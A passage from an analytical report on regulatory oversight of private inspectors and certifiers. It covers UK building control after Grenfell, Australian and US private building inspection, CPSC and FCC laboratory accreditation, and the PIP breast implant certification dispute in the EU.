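The British Board of Agrément, a private certifier, had certified the tower's cladding panels in 2008. Their manufacturer, Arconic, withheld test results showing that one form of the panel performed much worse in a fire. The inquiry blamed Arconic, but it also found that the board had failed to manage the conflict between attracting customers and examining products rigorously. UKAS, which accredits British laboratories and certifiers, had relied too much on the candour of the bodies it assessed.

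The inquiry proposed that a new construction regulator certify products itself. The UK government refused because this "would create a new conflict of interest within the regulator", according to its *Progress report September 2026* (2026). The regulator would presumably have had to judge complaints about its own certificates. The government instead proposed that private certifiers need a licence from the national regulator and follow a statutory code, with the regulator overseeing the whole process. As of September 2026, the government had not published its final plans.

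### The Building Safety Regulator and its delays

The Building Safety Act 2022 created the Building Safety Regulator. It made the regulator the building control authority for higher-risk buildings, which are mainly residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. Since October 2023, developers of these buildings have not been able to choose their inspector. The regulator began inside the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety agency, and became a separate body in January 2026.

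The Act also requires every building inspector, public or private, to register with the regulator and prove their competence. The panel welcomed this in principle but heard that the repeated exams might lead experienced inspectors to leave the profession. The regulator's data suggest that England is already about 2,000 inspectors short, and another 1,500 are likely to retire by 2035. Stricter competence tests can therefore reduce the number of inspections, at least for a time.

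A developer of a higher-risk building must get the regulator's approval at a stage called gateway 2 before construction begins. The regulator was supposed to decide on new buildings within 12 weeks, but in mid-2025 the median approval took 43 weeks. A year later it took 22, according to Specification Online's *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments* (2026). Over the same year, the approval rate in the regulator's Innovation Unit, a team formed in August 2025, rose from 39% to 91%.

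The low approval rate in 2025 is hard to interpret. The regulator may have been catching bad designs that private inspectors or councils would once have accepted. Developers may also have misunderstood what the new regulator required and submitted safe designs with poor paperwork. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to show a sample of rejected applications to inspectors who worked under the old rules and ask whether they would have approved them.

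The Building Safety Regulator's figures for April to June 2026 differ widely by type of work. External remediation mostly means replacing dangerous cladding.

| Gateway 2, April to June 2026 | New buildings and conversions | External remediation | Internal works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 37 | 85 | 237 |
| Approval rate | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Median approval time | 22 weeks | 35 weeks | 28 weeks |
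| Invalid or withdrawn | 17 | 12 | 299 |
| Cases in progress | 138 | 342 | 952 |

People living behind dangerous cladding waited longer for approval than developers of new flats. The approval rates also exclude 328 (48%) of the 687 cases that ended in those three months, because they were invalid or withdrawn before a decision. Most of these concerned internal works, such as changes to flats in an existing tower.

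The regulator has since become more productive but has not shortened its queue. It made 403 decisions in the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026 and approved about nine in ten, according to BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026). But it had 1,687 live cases, compared with 1,432 in the three categories above at midyear. A rush to apply before a new levy began on 1 October explains only part of the increase. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* shows 64 higher-risk building applications in September.

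The new regime did more than end developers' choice of inspector. The regulator was also new, had few staff, and demanded more detailed designs than many developers were used to supplying. It still depends on outsiders, since its staffing figures include people outside the organisation who work on applications. The delays are therefore weak evidence about whether a regulator could assign private inspectors quickly, but they do suggest that a government should hire and train people before it takes over such decisions.

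### The proposal to end developers' choice everywhere

For most buildings in England, developers can still choose who inspects their work. The Grenfell inquiry asked for an independent panel to consider whether people with a commercial interest should perform building control at all, and whether a national authority should do all of it. The government appointed Judith Hackitt, an engineer who had reviewed the building regulations after the fire, to chair the panel, and published the panel's report on 20 May 2026.

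The panel concluded that nobody designing a system from scratch would let developers choose their own regulator. The panel would keep private inspectors but stop clients from choosing them. New public organisations called building control bodies, fewer and larger than the present council departments, would take over the legal responsibilities. They would assign projects to inspectors based on each inspector's competence and capacity and the risk of the work, and would issue the completion certificates themselves. Councils' own building projects would go through the same process.

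Two versions are possible. In one, the new bodies would also employ inspectors and compete for the work they assign, so they would need strong internal barriers to stop them favouring their own staff. The panel preferred the second, in which the bodies would only assign, oversee and enforce, while private firms and council-owned companies did the routine checking. During the transition, a developer could state a preference, but the public body would decide.

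Assigned inspectors could not win repeat business by being lenient, and experiments in other industries give some support to assigning them. The panel also wants to explore fixed fees and set a minimum number of inspections for standard kinds of building. These rules would stop a firm from offering fewer visits at a lower price, no matter who chose the firm.

The panel would also let private inspectors issue compliance and stop notices, leaving prosecution to public bodies. An inspector could then stop dangerous work immediately without handing back the job. But while developers still choose their inspectors, a firm would have to issue the notice against a client that could hire someone else next time. The power would be more useful once a public body assigned inspectors.

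Warranties complicate the reform because NHBC and LABC, the organisation that represents council building control, both offer them together with inspections. Because a warranty provider may have to pay for defects, it has some of the same incentive to inspect carefully as a boiler insurer. The panel accepted this argument in principle but also heard that some providers treat building control as a cheap extra to help sell the warranty. The Grenfell inquiry found that NHBC had been unwilling to upset its customers by revealing how widely builders used combustible insulation on tall buildings.

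The panel based its case on reasoning about incentives and on what inspectors, officials and residents told it, because existing data do not reliably record inspections, their outcomes or enforcement. The regulator already collects performance indicators from inspection bodies, but the panel found these indicators inconsistent and often concerned with process. It recommended having no more than 20 indicators, focused on matters such as whether inspectors visited often enough and what happened when they found violations.

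Ministers accepted the panel's overall diagnosis but have not committed to ending developers' choice of inspector. The UK government's *Building Control Independent Panel report* (2026) promises further analysis and, where required, consultation. In September the government listed the inquiry's two recommendations on this subject as complete, but these were only that a panel should consider the questions. The government intends to introduce legislation for a single construction regulator based on the Building Safety Regulator. Gowling WLG, a law firm, reports that the government is still considering how building control would fit with that body.

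The panel warned against moving too fast, because taking work away from 250 or more councils while England tries to build 1.5 million homes could worsen the shortage of inspectors. Its proposals would also add layers of oversight, which cost money. The panel thought this worthwhile because correcting defects in finished buildings can cost much more, but it did not estimate either cost.

### Private certifiers in Australia

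Australian states opened building control to private inspectors in the 1990s, including Victoria in 1994 and New South Wales in 1998. A private certifier in New South Wales can approve construction and issue the occupation certificate that lets people move in, powers that many governments keep for themselves.

In 2017 Australia's building ministers asked Peter Shergold, a former head of the federal public service, and Bronwyn Weir, a lawyer, to review enforcement across the country. Their report, *Building Confidence* (2018), found that private surveyors have a conflict of interest when the people they oversee can choose and pay them. It also criticised governments for weak supervision and too few audits.

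Shergold and Weir proposed legal limits on conflicts of interest, a code of conduct, stronger supervisory powers for surveyors and a duty to report violations. They also wanted site inspections to be compulsory at set stages of construction, and audit plans and results to be published. They did not recommend a return to public inspection. They consulted officials and industry and read earlier reviews but did not re-inspect a sample of buildings, so their report is better evidence of gaps in the rules than of how many unsafe buildings had been approved.

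Residents had to leave two Sydney apartment buildings after cracks appeared, Opal Tower in December 2018 and Mascot Towers in June 2019. The evacuations made the subject urgent, and New South Wales appointed a building commissioner and passed new laws on certifiers, designers and apartment construction. A builder may not appoint a certifier on a homeowner's behalf, but a developer that owns the land can still choose its own certifier.

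The state also began to check more apartment buildings itself. Since September 2020, developers have had to notify the regulator several months before they expect to finish a building. State inspectors can then visit and, if they find a serious defect, block the occupation certificate. Buyers usually do not have to complete their purchase without that certificate, so the developer has a strong reason to make repairs. Each visit at this stage therefore gives a regulator with few inspectors a lot of influence.

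A 2021 survey for the state found serious defects in the shared parts of 39% of recently built apartment buildings of at least four storeys. Most of these buildings predated the new powers. The figure does not measure how often certifiers wrongly approved buildings, because some defects may have been outside what a certifier had to check. The survey also had no comparison group of buildings that public inspectors had approved.

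Before these reforms, Jeroen van der Heijden had compared Australian and Canadian systems with different mixtures of public and private inspection, in his 2009 doctoral study and in articles such as *Smart Privatization* (2010). He relied mainly on documents and interviews with people who worked in those systems. Australian interviewees credited private inspectors with faster service and specialised knowledge, but also described pressure from clients. Private firms tended to take the more profitable jobs and leave the rest to councils.

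Van der Heijden concluded that private inspectors worked better as a supplement to public oversight, as in some Canadian cities, than as competitors of public inspectors. His interviews help to explain how the systems worked, but many interviewees had a professional interest in what he concluded. He did not measure defects. The places he studied also differed in their laws, building industries and public staffing, so his studies cannot establish how much of any difference in safety was due to the inspectors.

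### American laws that let owners hire an inspector

Florida has allowed private inspection since 2002, according to The Builder's Daily's *3rd-Party Options Gain Traction Battling Code Inspection Friction*. An owner or contractor tells the local building department that they will use a "private provider", usually an architect, engineer or licensed inspector. The provider can review the plans, inspect the work or do both, but may not check work that its own firm designed or built. Florida requires the provider to carry liability insurance.

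The local building department still issues the certificate of occupancy. It can also audit private providers, but state law limits how often it may audit the same one. This limit protects providers from harassment by officials who resent the competition. It may also prevent a department from checking a busy provider as often as it would like, even when it has good reason to distrust that provider.

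The Builder's Daily lists other states that have followed: Texas and New Jersey in 2023, then Tennessee and Utah in 2024. States including Wisconsin, Maryland, Virginia, South Carolina and Georgia also permit private inspections in some form. Supporters mainly argue that cities cannot find enough inspectors and that idle building sites are expensive.

The one striking figure on speed comes from Inspected.com, which sells private inspections. It says that Holiday Builders, a Florida housebuilder, used to take about 300 days from breaking ground to a certificate of occupancy, and took 131 a year after hiring the company. Inspected.com inspects by video, which saves travel and leaves a recording that someone else can check. But the reduction is implausibly large for inspections alone. Supplies, labour and the houses may also have changed, and the company gave no figures for similar builders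 that kept using city inspectors.

The North Carolina General Assembly's *Construction Inspection Efficiency Act* (2026), a bill filed on 30 April, would let an owner or contractor hire a private inspector only if the local department failed to inspect within ten business days or by an agreed date. The bill excludes boilers and lifts. A city with enough staff to meet the deadlines could keep all its inspections.

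Private inspectors would need a state certificate, which would usually require an exam. Public inspectors who were already certified would not need a new one. Private inspectors could not inspect a project if they or their close relatives had a financial interest in it, or if their firm had supplied labour, materials or designs for it. The state could suspend or revoke the certificate of anyone who signed a report on an inspection that never took place.

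But under the bill, payment for an inspection does not by itself create a prohibited financial interest. Its conflict rules would stop an inspector from checking a brother's house, but they would not address an inspector's interest in winning another contract from the same builder. A local official who refused, without legal authority, to accept a private report could also lose the certificate needed for the job. That would prevent obstruction, but it might also make officials hesitate to challenge a report that looked wrong.

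### How Washington, D.C. checks its private inspectors

Washington, D.C. has used private inspectors since the early 2000s. Owners can hire a private agency to review plans or inspect construction on the city's behalf. The Department of Buildings approves the agencies and checks their work in several ways, which the programme's manager described in a trade journal article, *D.C.'s Third-Party Program* (Colón, 2025).

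When an agency applies for certification, city staff examine its business licence, insurance, professional certificates and years of experience. About 100 agencies have passed. When an agency applies to renew, the city also considers how well it has performed, so an agency with a poor record can lose future work even if no single mistake was serious enough for a penalty.

The next step is a document audit, in which city staff look up the records for an address to find out who owns the property, what the permit allows and whether the required inspections took place. They can do this from a desk. The audit should reveal a missing visit or work that went beyond the permit, but it cannot show that an inspector came on time and overlooked a badly fixed beam.

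The city uses oversight inspections, in which a city employee visits during the private inspection or shortly afterwards and looks for the same faults. The city then sends the agency a report so that the agency can learn from anything it missed. Texas did not routinely do this for boilers. An inspector who knows a city employee is watching will probably be more careful than usual, so an unannounced visit later the same day would be a better test of ordinary work.

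The timing also helps to settle disputes. Colón (2026), in *Building Trust in D.C.'s Third-Party Oversight*, writes that residents often blame a poor inspection when they see a construction fault. Sometimes the contractor did the bad work after the inspector left, or went beyond the permit. In other cases the resident expected more than a standard inspection can verify. Someone who checks the work on the day can distinguish these cases much more easily than someone who arrives a year later.

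If the city suspects negligence, it investigates. Staff review the audits, oversight reports, photographs and interviews, and recommend a penalty if they find the agency at fault. A minor error, such as using the wrong form, brings a warning. For serious negligence that could endanger occupants, the city can put an agency on probation, suspend it or remove it from the programme.

Agencies sometimes complain that the city enforces its rules unevenly and hurts their business. Colón describes monthly meetings where they can raise these complaints and help improve procedures. The meetings are sensible because an agency is more likely to correct a mistake if it understands the rule. But a regulator that depends on about 100 private agencies has a reason to keep them content, so it would help to let residents and builders join the discussions, as the city is considering.

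In 2021 the city introduced an online system called Tertius, which uses standard forms, tracks scheduled inspections and records the inspector's location. Agencies had been submitting a few hundred reports a year. In fiscal year 2024 they submitted almost 60,000, according to Colón. Construction cannot have grown that much, so the city had probably been receiving reports on only a small fraction of private inspections, even though the programme had been running for well over a decade.

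Colón's articles give no figures for how many oversight inspections the city makes, how often its staff find something the private inspector missed, or how many agencies it has disciplined. They also do not compare the speed of private and city inspections. The programme has most of the parts a regulator would want, but without those numbers nobody outside it can tell how well they work.

The city could collect useful error rates with few staff. If it re-inspected a random 1% of the 60,000 reports submitted each year, it would make 600 visits, roughly a year's work for one employee making three a day. That would give a fair estimate of the error rate for the whole programme, but it would not be enough to judge individual agencies, since each of the 100 agencies would get only about six visits. If one in twenty of an agency's reports was a false pass, and the city's inspectors recognised every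 one they saw, six visits would have only about a 26% chance of finding any. Thirty visits per agency would raise the chance to about 79% but require five employees.

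## Accredited laboratories and certifiers for consumer goods, radio equipment and medical devices

A laboratory that tests toys has an easier job than a building inspector in one respect, because the law sets a numerical limit on lead in toys and a second laboratory can retest the same toy. But a factory may make a million toys, and the laboratory sees only a few, which the manufacturer usually supplies. The manufacturer also chooses and pays the laboratory.

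American regulators allow children's products and radio equipment to be sold based on private tests, and European regulators rely on private certifiers for many medical devices. They all use accreditation or similar official approval to keep out incompetent and dishonest firms, but some have been approved anyway. Laboratories have copied test data and issued reports under another laboratory's emblem, and a French company filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a certifier inspected it every year or so. Regulators often learned of such frauds from outsiders, and until recently the American agencies rarely withdrew a laboratory's approval for misconduct.

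### How a toy reaches American shops

In 2007, companies recalled millions of toys in the United States, many of them made in China, because their paint contained lead. Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act in 2008. The law limits lead to 90 parts per million in the paint on children's products and, since 2011, to 100 parts per million in other parts that a child can touch. It also made a voluntary industry standard for toys mandatory.

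An importer who wants to sell a painted toy truck must have a sample tested at a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has accepted for that test. If the truck passes, the importer signs a Children's Product Certificate based on the results. The certificate is the importer's legal promise, not the laboratory's, that the truck complies, and the CPSC does not approve the truck itself.

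The US Consumer Product Safety Commission could not approve every product with the staff it has. It had funds for 534 employees in fiscal year 2025 and is responsible for more than 10,000 types of product, according to *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. About 140 million shipments of children's products entered the country in fiscal year 2024.

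The CPSC does not examine the laboratories in person either. It accepts accreditation from any body that belongs to the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, whose members review one another's work. The accrediting body assesses each laboratory against an international standard and reassesses it at least every five years. CPSC officials told GAO that running their own accreditation scheme would have taken a lot of staff and money.

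The laboratory then applies to the CPSC and renews its application every two years. Two reviewers check its certificate and compare the list of tests with the one on the accreditation body's website. This is a sensible use of a small staff, but it mostly confirms that the accreditation body has found the laboratory competent.

The CPSC checks some products itself. It has investigators at 23 of the country's 328 ports, where they screen goods for lead with handheld devices and ask for certificates and test reports. If a product fails, they can send it to the CPSC's laboratory. The agency carried out over 65,000 import examinations in fiscal year 2024. Even if all of them had been of children's products, that would be about one for every 2,100 shipments.

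Investigators pick the shipments that look most suspicious. This catches more bad products than random selection would, but nobody can use the results to estimate how many toys on sale contain too much lead. A failure at the port also doesn't prove that a laboratory made a mistake, because the importer may never have had the toy tested, or the factory may have changed the paint after sending a good sample. In a 2018 study, the CPSC found that shipments without a certificate were five times more likely to break its rules.

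### Laboratories that manufacturers own

A manufacturer may use its own laboratory if the CPSC agrees that the laboratory is protected enough from its owner. The CPSC calls these laboratories "firewalled". In September 2025 it listed 702 accepted laboratories, of which 37 were firewalled, 59 belonged wholly or partly to governments, and the other 606 were independent.

Staff at an in-house laboratory can test quickly and know the product well, but they work for the company that wants the toy to pass, so the law requires more than accreditation. The laboratory must have procedures to protect results from pressure, to tell the CPSC immediately if the manufacturer tries to influence or hide them, and to let employees report such pressure to the CPSC in confidence. It also submits organisation charts showing its place in the company.

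CPSC staff look for past violations among products linked to the laboratory, a committee recommends whether to accept it, and the commissioners vote. In an early case, according to the CPSC, they accepted four firewalled laboratories by five votes to none. The committee does not review renewals, although staff check for violations again. In June 2025, the agency removed a firewalled laboratory owned by the manufacturer Jetta from its active list until Jetta supplied more information.

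Independent laboratories get less scrutiny. GAO found that the CPSC did not routinely compare their past results with the products that later failed, mainly because it lacked staff. Yet the only two laboratories that the agency expelled for misconduct between 2014 and August 2025 were independent. An independent laboratory that tests toys still depends on toy companies for its income, so it seems odd to reserve the best check for the 37 laboratories with the most obvious conflict of interest.

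The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, is stricter about ownership. Its recognised laboratories, which test and certify electrical and other equipment used at work, must be independent of the equipment's manufacturers and sellers. OSHA assesses the laboratories itself and requires them to inspect factories after approving a product, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to submit one design and sell another. *Harnessing Private Regulation* (McAllister 2014) compares this scheme with seven other federal programmes.

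### How the CPSC finds bad laboratories

The CPSC recorded 21 investigations of laboratories from 2014 to August 2025, and 19 of them began with information from outside the agency. It returned 17 laboratories to active status and withdrew its acceptance of two. The other two investigations began in 2025, and one was still open that August.

Shenzhen LCS, one of the two laboratories whose acceptance the CPSC withdrew, had issued false test reports. According to the CPSC list of former laboratories, a Chinese government body punished it in June 2021, but the CPSC did not withdraw its acceptance until December 2023. The other, Bay Area Compliance Laboratories in Dongguan, had used a different laboratory's address and emblem on about 690 reports over roughly ten years. It should have had at least two accreditation examinations in that time.

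The agency has since become much more aggressive. It withdrew its acceptance of four more laboratories in January 2026 (CPSC, 2026) and of a fifth in April. Its list and GAO describe no other withdrawals for misconduct or suspended accreditation from 2014 to early June 2026.

| Laboratory | CPSC withdrew it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen LCS | December 2023 | False test reports |
| Bay Area Compliance, Dongguan | December 2023 | Another laboratory's address and emblem on about 690 reports |
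| Shenzhen GTT | January 2026 | Falsified reports and an undisclosed move |
| Dongguan True Safety | January 2026 | Concealed that its accreditation was suspended |
| Fujian Berton | January 2026 | Concealed that its accreditation was revoked |
| Shenzhen HUAK | January 2026 | Passed furniture that later failed tip-over tests; poor testing of children's products |
| Zhejiang RTS | April 2026 | Accreditation suspended for cause |

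All seven laboratories are in China, where factories make most of the toys that Americans buy. We cannot tell whether Chinese laboratories cheat more often than others without knowing how many accepted laboratories are there and how closely the CPSC examined each one. The sudden rise in 2026 also reflects changes in enforcement more than changes in fraud. Peter Feldman, the acting chairman, had complained in 2022 that the agency relied too heavily on laboratories' own statements.

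Two of the laboratories stayed on the CPSC's list after losing their accreditation, because the agency had relied on them to report the loss. In February 2025, prompted by an email from Amazon, the CPSC asked China's national accreditation body about another laboratory, in Dongguan, and was told that the body no longer accredited it.

Honest laboratories also stayed on the list too long. One that closed in spring 2024 was still listed as active for about 18 months, and another still appeared on the public search page a year after leaving the programme. These are small clerical failures, but importers who check the list need it to be accurate. An automatic daily comparison with the accreditation bodies' lists would probably prevent most of them.

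The agency could also learn a lot from its own port examinations. Its 2018 study found that products tested by certain laboratories violated the rules more often than others. Under a rule due to take effect in July 2026, importers must electronically file the place and date of testing when goods arrive. This should make it much easier to connect violations to laboratories. GAO found in January that the CPSC had no detailed plan to ensure that importers would file on time or truthfully.

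Such statistics can show where to look but seldom prove misconduct. Suppose that 2% of examined shipments fail on average, and that inspectors have examined 100 shipments of products passed by each of 700 laboratories. A laboratory with the average failure rate has only about one chance in 1,100 of having 8 or more of its 100 shipments fail. But if all 700 laboratories were equally good, at least one would still have that many failures about half the time. The right response to such a result would be to buy more products that the laboratory had passed and test them again.

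The 2008 law also requires the CPSC to review its lead limits at least every five years and lower them if that is technologically feasible. Officials told GAO that limited resources had kept the agency from ever doing so. Laboratories cannot do this job for the CPSC, and even one that measures lead perfectly may pass a toy that an updated limit would ban.

### Radio equipment and its private certifiers

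The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) delegates more than the CPSC does. Phones, wireless earbuds and other devices that transmit radio signals can interfere with other equipment or expose users to too much radio energy. For most of these devices, a private laboratory measures the signals and a private certifier, called a telecommunication certification body, decides whether the device may go on sale.

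The certifier reads the laboratory's report and the rest of the manufacturer's application. If it approves the device, it sends the FCC everything it relied on, and the FCC publishes whatever is not confidential. In early 2026 there were 39 certifiers, 23 of them in the United States, and about 600 test laboratories, according to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026). Some equipment needs only a declaration from its supplier and does not have to be tested at an accredited laboratory.

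The FCC set up this system in 1998 to spend less time on applications and more on enforcement, but it kept the hardest cases. If a device uses technology that lacks mature test methods, the certifier must ask the FCC for guidance before approving it, and FCC staff may question the results or demand a sample. The agency's engineers therefore still get some practice judging tests, while private certifiers handle the routine work.

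Certifiers also have to retest some of the products they have approved, and FCC guidance sets the share at 5%. A certifier can ask the manufacturer for a sample and test whether the device on sale still matches the one that passed. Certifiers have been unsure whether they must reach 5% within the calendar year, since they cannot know in advance how many devices they will approve.

This is more re-inspection than most private inspectors face, but the certifier is checking its own decision about its own client, and a failure may embarrass both. A manufacturer can also send a carefully chosen sample, so buying the device from a shop would be better. Some manufacturers do not cooperate, and a certifier that suspects a competitor of sloppy retesting has had no clear way to report it.

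In April 2026 the FCC ordered its staff to write new procedures for retesting, publish significant failures, and set up a confidential channel for people in the industry to report violations. The testing company SGS had suggested that the FCC choose which approvals to audit, and the agency agreed in general that it should be more active. It did not adopt a ban on certifiers reviewing tests by laboratories with the same owner, so certifiers can still have a conflict of interest.

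### Copied test results

The FCC's investigation of SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Dongguan, shows that retesting can miss copied data. The laboratory admitted copying data from one test report to another, according to the FCC's *In Latest ‘Bad Labs’ Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026). The agency found that 33 product approvals had apparently relied on identical reports, often for completely different products. SLG-CPC blamed inadequate review by its staff.

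If certifiers had picked 5% of approvals at random, they would have had about an 82% chance of retesting at least one of those 33 products. But the retest might well have found nothing wrong, because earbuds can stay within the radio limits even if nobody measured them the first time. A certifier that saw only how the earbuds performed would have no reason to suspect the original report.

Comparing reports with each other would have worked better. A certifier normally has little reason to study reports on other certifiers' clients, but the FCC receives reports from every certifier. A fairly simple program could search these reports for identical measurements, since two different devices should almost never produce the same long series of numbers. The FCC's database is old, and in April the agency asked for ideas on improving its ability to analyse the data.

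On 9 June the agency began proceedings to withdraw SLG-CPC's recognition. It had other ways to punish fraud, but had used them mainly against manufacturers. In 2024, for example, it proposed the maximum fine for a Chinese maker of doorbell cameras that had submitted false certifications. Foreign companies can be hard to reach with an American legal notice, so a foreign laboratory may fear losing the right to test for the American market more than any other penalty.

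### Laboratories with Chinese state owners

Most of the FCC's recent withdrawals were unrelated to test accuracy. Until 2015, the agency accepted laboratories only in the United States and in countries that had agreed to recognise American ones (FCC, 2026). It then accepted laboratories elsewhere, and manufacturers moved much of their testing close to their factories. By 2024, laboratories in the United States tested 3.6% of newly approved devices, and those in countries with reciprocal agreements tested another 12.5%.

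In May 2025 the FCC barred laboratories and certifiers that a foreign adversary owns or controls. Its rules treat a stake of 10% or more as ownership, and they require laboratories to disclose anyone who holds 5% or more. The main concern is national security, because a test laboratory sees new devices before they go on sale and a hostile government could use it to steal designs. The FCC also wants the power to make a laboratory answer questions, which is difficult if a foreign state controls it.

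The FCC (2025) reports that it started proceedings against seven laboratories as soon as the rules took effect in September 2025. By the end of April 2026 it had withdrawn, refused or declined to renew recognition for 23 laboratories. Several were joint ventures with well-known Western testing companies, including UL and TÜV Rheinland.

The FCC applied the ownership rule to another joint venture, a Shenzhen laboratory in which the Swiss company SGS indirectly owned 85% and a Chinese state company owned 15%. The laboratory argued that SGS was in control because it appointed seven of the ten directors and chose the general manager. The FCC still withdrew its recognition on 13 November 2026 because the state company's stake exceeded the rule's 10% threshold (D'Attaray, 2026, *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake*). It rejected only tests done after that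 date.

A fixed limit on ownership is easy for a small staff to apply, because they can check shareholders without deciding who really controls the laboratory. But they learn little from it about the quality of the tests. The accreditation bodies examine competence and do not consider national security, so the FCC needs both checks.

A much larger restriction followed on 29 October 2026, when the FCC voted unanimously to block Chinese laboratories from the programme, according to *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* (Neenan, 2026). Those laboratories had tested more than 82% of the new devices approved in 2025. The rule covers laboratories in any country without reciprocal recognition, and the transition lasts until December 2028.

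If the number of new devices stays the same, laboratories elsewhere will have to test more than five times as many as they did in 2025. Testing companies have two years to build or expand laboratories, and the FCC is offering faster review of new technologies to manufacturers that test in approved countries. The plan still relies heavily on private firms hiring and training engineers quickly, and Europe's experience with medical devices suggests that this can take much longer than a regulator expects.

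### The PIP breast implants

In the EU, private certifiers called notified bodies, rather than governments, certify most medical devices that carry more than a low risk. Member states designate these bodies, and manufacturers hire them. Once a manufacturer has a certificate from any notified body, it can sell the device throughout the EU.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, a notified body, to assess its silicone breast implants. Under the rules of the time, a notified body examined the implant's design and the company's quality system, meaning its procedures for buying materials, making the product and checking it. After issuing a certificate, it had to monitor whether the company followed those procedures. According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019), the notified body could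 inspect without warning.

PIP's design documents named a medical silicone gel from an approved supplier, but the company filled many of its breast implants with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone. Employees removed the evidence before TÜV Rheinland's annual inspections, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case*.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to a later judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. TÜV Rheinland did not look at PIP's business records or have any implants examined. Its inspectors therefore compared PIP's own paperwork with a factory that PIP had prepared for them, which can reveal disorganisation but is a poor way to detect deception.

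Doctors raised the alarm after noticing that PIP implants ruptured unusually often. The French medicines agency inspected the factory in March 2010 and found the unapproved gel. Around 300,000 women had received the implants. Regulators found ruptures in about a quarter of the implants that surgeons later removed. That share overstates the rate for all PIP implants if women with symptoms were more likely to have theirs removed. A French court sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

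### What the courts decided about TÜV Rheinland

Thousands of women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland. They argued that it had been careless, and that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that PIP had not bought enough of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland replied that nobody in its position could have detected such a sophisticated fraud.

In November 2013, a court in Toulon found that TÜV Rheinland had "neglected its duties of checking and vigilance" and ordered it to compensate hundreds of women and several distributors (Jeanneaud, 2013, *French court finds German firm liable in implants scandal*). A court in Aix-en-Provence overturned the ruling in 2015. FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* noted that notified bodies could make unannounced visits before the scandal but did not do so routinely.

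German courts sided with TÜV Rheinland from the start, rejecting a claim by a patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, in Frankenthal in 2013 and again on appeal. Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body, as CMS's *PIP-case* (2017) recounts.

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might break the rules. *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) described the ruling as a clarification of duties more than a verdict on this firm. The court left compensation to national law, so courts in different countries could treat the same conduct differently, a problem Taylor Wessing (2017) noted at the time.

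The weakness of this rule is that a certifier that never looks at invoices is unlikely to find the evidence that would oblige it to look harder. A cautious certifier might inspect more anyway to protect its reputation, but each extra check costs money, and a client can switch to a competitor that does only what the law requires.

The German patients lost in more than 240 decisions, and the last claim has ended, according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants*. The French courts disagreed. In 2018 France's supreme court set aside the Aix ruling and ordered a new hearing. In January 2021 the Court of Appeal in Versailles found no breach of duty, as the company emphasises in its *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal*. In May 2021 the Paris court found that the company had been negligent.

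The French criminal courts treated TÜV Rheinland as a victim of the fraud, according to the company's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*. TÜV Rheinland could still have been negligent, because a victim can be deceived through its own carelessness. The fraud also seems to have been detectable, since French officials found the gel when they looked for it, though knowing about the ruptures helped them.

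The long dispute shows regulators how little a certifier may risk when it gives a false pass. In Germany, TÜV Rheinland owed the patients nothing. In France, it could be held liable, but patients had to wait many years to find out whether it was. TÜV Rheinland kept its status as a notified body and won designation under the stricter rules that followed.

### Stricter rules and too few certifiers

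The European Commission recommended unannounced visits in 2013, and the Medical Device Regulation made them compulsory when it took full effect in May 2021. A notified body must visit each manufacturer without warning at least once every five years, in addition to its yearly inspections. It must also test samples from the factory or the market.

Another of the new checks seems written with PIP in mind. For the riskiest devices, the notified body has to check, where appropriate, that the amount of material a company bought or produced matches the number of finished devices. A company that made 10,000 implants but bought only enough approved gel for 4,000 would have to account for the other 6,000. An auditor can do this check with simple arithmetic, without a chemist. PIP might have forged its invoices as well, but they would not have matched its supplier's records.

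The EU also made it harder to become a notified body. Countries used to designate their own certifiers with little outside scrutiny, so manufacturers could look for a lenient certifier in a lenient country. Since 2013, experts from the Commission and other member states have joined the assessments. This change removed many more certifiers than any court case did. The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from around 80 to fewer than 60 within a few years, as some lost their designation and others gave up.

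The 2017 regulation then required all the remaining certifiers to apply again. Only 20 had been designated when the regulation took full effect in May 2021, and they had more work to do on each device. By October 2022 there were 36, which had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission. Even if they had issued all of those certificates since May 2021, the remaining 6,130 applications would have taken more than four years at the same pace.

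The Commission counted nearly 23,000 older certificates that were about to expire, some 17,000 of them in the first five months of 2024. If nobody was free to assess a device before its certificate expired, hospitals could have lost access to it, even if they had used it safely for years. Small manufacturers also complained that they could not find a notified body willing to take them on.

In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for most of the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others, if the manufacturer had applied in time and the device was not unacceptably dangerous. The number of designated certifiers had grown to about 50 by 2025. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the regulation, partly to reduce delays and costs. The EU also plans to use notified bodies for some high-risk AI systems under its AI Act, which will need its own specialists.

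The PIP reforms were mostly sensible, but the EU raised the standard for certifiers and increased the work on each device at the same time, before enough certifiers were ready. As a result, devices with certificates from the old system could still be on sale in December 2026, more than sixteen years after French inspectors found the industrial gel.

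## Laboratory testing of voting machines

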